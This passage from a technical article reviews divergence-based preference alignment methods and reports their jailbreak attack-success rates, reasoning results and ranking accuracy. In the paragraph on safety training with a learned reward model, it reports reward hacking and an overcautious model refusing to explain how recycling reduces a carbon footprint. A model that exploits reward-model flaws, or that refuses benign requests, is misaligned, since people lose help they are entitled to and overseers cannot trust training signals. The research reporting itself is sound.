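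*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, submitted to ICLR 2026, offers a related interpretation in which RLHF and DPO maximise mutual information, which is itself a KL divergence.

### The safety experiments of 2025

In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Haldar, Wang and colleagues trained five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used "compliance-refusal" data. For a harmless prompt, the aligned answer is helpful and the unaligned answer is a stock refusal. For a harmful prompt, the aligned answer is the stock refusal and the unaligned answer is harmful text from a model without safety training. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark that succeeded against each trained model.

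| Model | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2 | 13.3 | 4.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7 | 40.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

DPO had the worst result on four of the five models, as predicted. BCO was best on three and KLDO on two. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judged KLDO's answers better than DPO's on four models and better than BCO's on three.

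Haldar, Wang and colleagues also measured the distance between the clusters of activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Attacks tended to succeed less often when the clusters were farther apart. The correlation was −0.44, so distance accounts for about a fifth of the variation in attack success. Within a single model the relation can reverse. On Gemma, KLDO's clusters were more than three times as far apart as BCO's, yet more attacks succeeded against KLDO. On Llama 2, BCO had the least separation of the four methods, and no attacks succeeded against it.

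The paper proves that a classifier built from the ideal policy's answer probabilities would always identify harmful prompts, but this result also doesn't show that the activations form separate clusters.

Changing the data had a clearer effect. In ordinary preference data, the rejected answer to a harmless prompt is a slightly worse helpful answer. When Haldar, Wang and colleagues replaced those rejected answers with stock refusals, attack success on Llama 3.2 1B fell by 30% for DPO and by 51% to 59% for the other three methods. This fits the prediction that training works better when the two distributions differ more.

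### Building the two distributions from rewards

Answers scored by a program don't come labelled as aligned or unaligned, so Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, use the scores to create the two groups. Their f-GRPO algorithm samples several answers to each prompt from the latest policy. Answers that score above the average for that prompt stand in for the aligned distribution, and the others for the unaligned one. Each answer gets a weight proportional to exp(r)/π_old if it is above average and exp(−r)/π_old if it is below, where r is the answer's reward and π_old is the policy that produced the samples. Dividing by π_old corrects for how often the policy writes each answer. The algorithm puts the weighted answers into the general loss and scales each term by how far its reward is from the average.

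In the three-answer example the average reward is 0.70, so B and C are aligned because they score above it, and A is unaligned. After an exact update, the best policy never gives A. If B and C keep their relative proportions, that policy is (0, 0.6, 0.4). The average reward is then 1.4, so only C is above average, and the next round leaves only C. If rewards are 0 or 1, a single exact round gives the reference model restricted to correct answers, which STaR and other filtering methods also target.

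The two groups never overlap, because no answer is both above and below average. Their divergence is therefore at its maximum whatever the rewards are. The divergence estimate is uninformative here, although the loss still moves the policy in a useful direction.

Haldar, Mei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three mathematics datasets and compared six divergences with ordinary GRPO. In one run with the smaller model, all six beat GRPO on MATH-500 by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The versions using two of the f-divergences, Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger, had a better average rank than GRPO in all six combinations of model and dataset. The KL version ranked below GRPO for both models trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

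Safety was harder because no program can check it, so a learned reward model supplied the scores, and GRPO did badly. Haldar, Mei and colleagues blame reward hacking, where training exploits flaws in the reward model, and show a small GRPO-trained model refusing to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. Refusing requests indiscriminately can't be the whole explanation, since 62% of one set of attacks still succeeded against the larger GRPO model. A hybrid, f-HAL, averages the f-GRPO loss with the general loss on labelled answers. It did far better than f-GRPO alone, but for the smaller model, training only on labelled answers was usually slightly better than the hybrid.

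### Ranked answers

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, October 2026) extended the loss to ranked lists with a method called f-RPO. An answer can count as both aligned and unaligned, depending on which other answer it is compared with. High ranks get more weight on the aligned side, and comparisons between distant ranks get more weight than those between neighbours. With three answers, the best counts only as aligned and the worst only as unaligned, while the middle one has weight 1/3 on the aligned side and 2/9 on the unaligned side. Haldar, Xing and Song prove that, with these weights, the ideal implicit reward never ranks a worse answer above a better one. With two answers, f-RPO reduces to the general loss.

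In the experiments, five models of varying ability answered each prompt, and a reward model ranked the answers. The table shows how well a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced these rankings after training. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Training | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.031 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 |
| DPO on rankings | 0.113 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 |
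| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 |
| f-RPO, chi-squared | 0.105 |
| f-RPO, Jensen-Shannon | 0.104 |
| f-RPO, Hellinger | 0.094 |
| f-RPO, KL | 0.093 |

Two of the six versions clearly beat DPO on rankings, and the others did slightly worse. Even the best correlation was low. Answer quality improved more visibly. A GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the total variation model's answers to the base model's 81% of the time for Qwen 1.5B, compared with 57% for DPO on rankings. For Llama 8B the figures were 55% and 49%.

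### Does the divergence predict which loss works?

The argument for KLDO was that KL responds most strongly when two distributions are far apart. Later results from the same group do not support this argument. In the 2026 safety tests with labelled answers, the KL version of the general loss was the least robust of the six divergences at both model sizes, and it tied with Hellinger for last in the ranking test. No divergence was best in every test. Chi-squared was the most robust for the 7-billion-parameter safety model, reverse KL was the most robust for the smaller one, and Jensen-Shannon had the best average rank in mathematics.

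Two losses can also estimate the same divergence but perform differently. The formulas for KTO and the total variation version of the general loss differ only by a factor of ½, an additive constant and KTO's reference level z₀. Yet on the larger model, 68% of attacks from the SALAD benchmark succeeded after KTO training, and 39% after training with the total variation version. The factor of ½ halves the minimum but, as with f-DPG, should have little effect on optimisation.

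The compliance-refusal data help explain why the choice of divergence predicts so little about the results. The aligned answer to a harmful prompt is one fixed sentence and the unaligned answers are harmful text, so the two distributions hardly overlap. Total variation is therefore close to its maximum of 1, and KL is practically infinite. Under every method, the ideal model never gives an unaligned answer, so differences in the results must come from how training proceeds and how the model generalises to unfamiliar attacks.

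KTO and BCO differ in how strongly they push down bad answers. If a harmful answer has an implicit reward 5 points above the reference level, KTO pushes it down with a force of σ(5)(1 − σ(5)), about 0.007, because its loss curve is almost flat there. BCO's force is σ(5), about 0.993, roughly 150 times as large. KTO can therefore leave the worst answers almost untouched, even though its loss is lowest when they are gone.

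Reverse KL and chi-squared were the two most robust versions on the larger model, but they treat unaligned answers differently. Reverse KL pushes them down with the same force however rare they become, while chi-squared stops once their implicit reward reaches −2. Haldar, Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of divergence may affect training on finite data, and they do not try to identify the best one.

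The identity is also only approximate for a real policy, because the proofs let the implicit reward be any function, while a policy's probabilities must add up to one. In the refuse-or-comply example, BCO's ideal score for refusing is log 3, which at β = 1 would require a probability of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Subtracting a constant from both implicit rewards fixes this for a single prompt, since δ absorbs the shift. But each prompt needs a different shift and the loss has only one δ, so with many prompts the minimum generally stays above the theorem's value. KLDO has the same limitation, but DPO does not, because any shift cancels within a pair.
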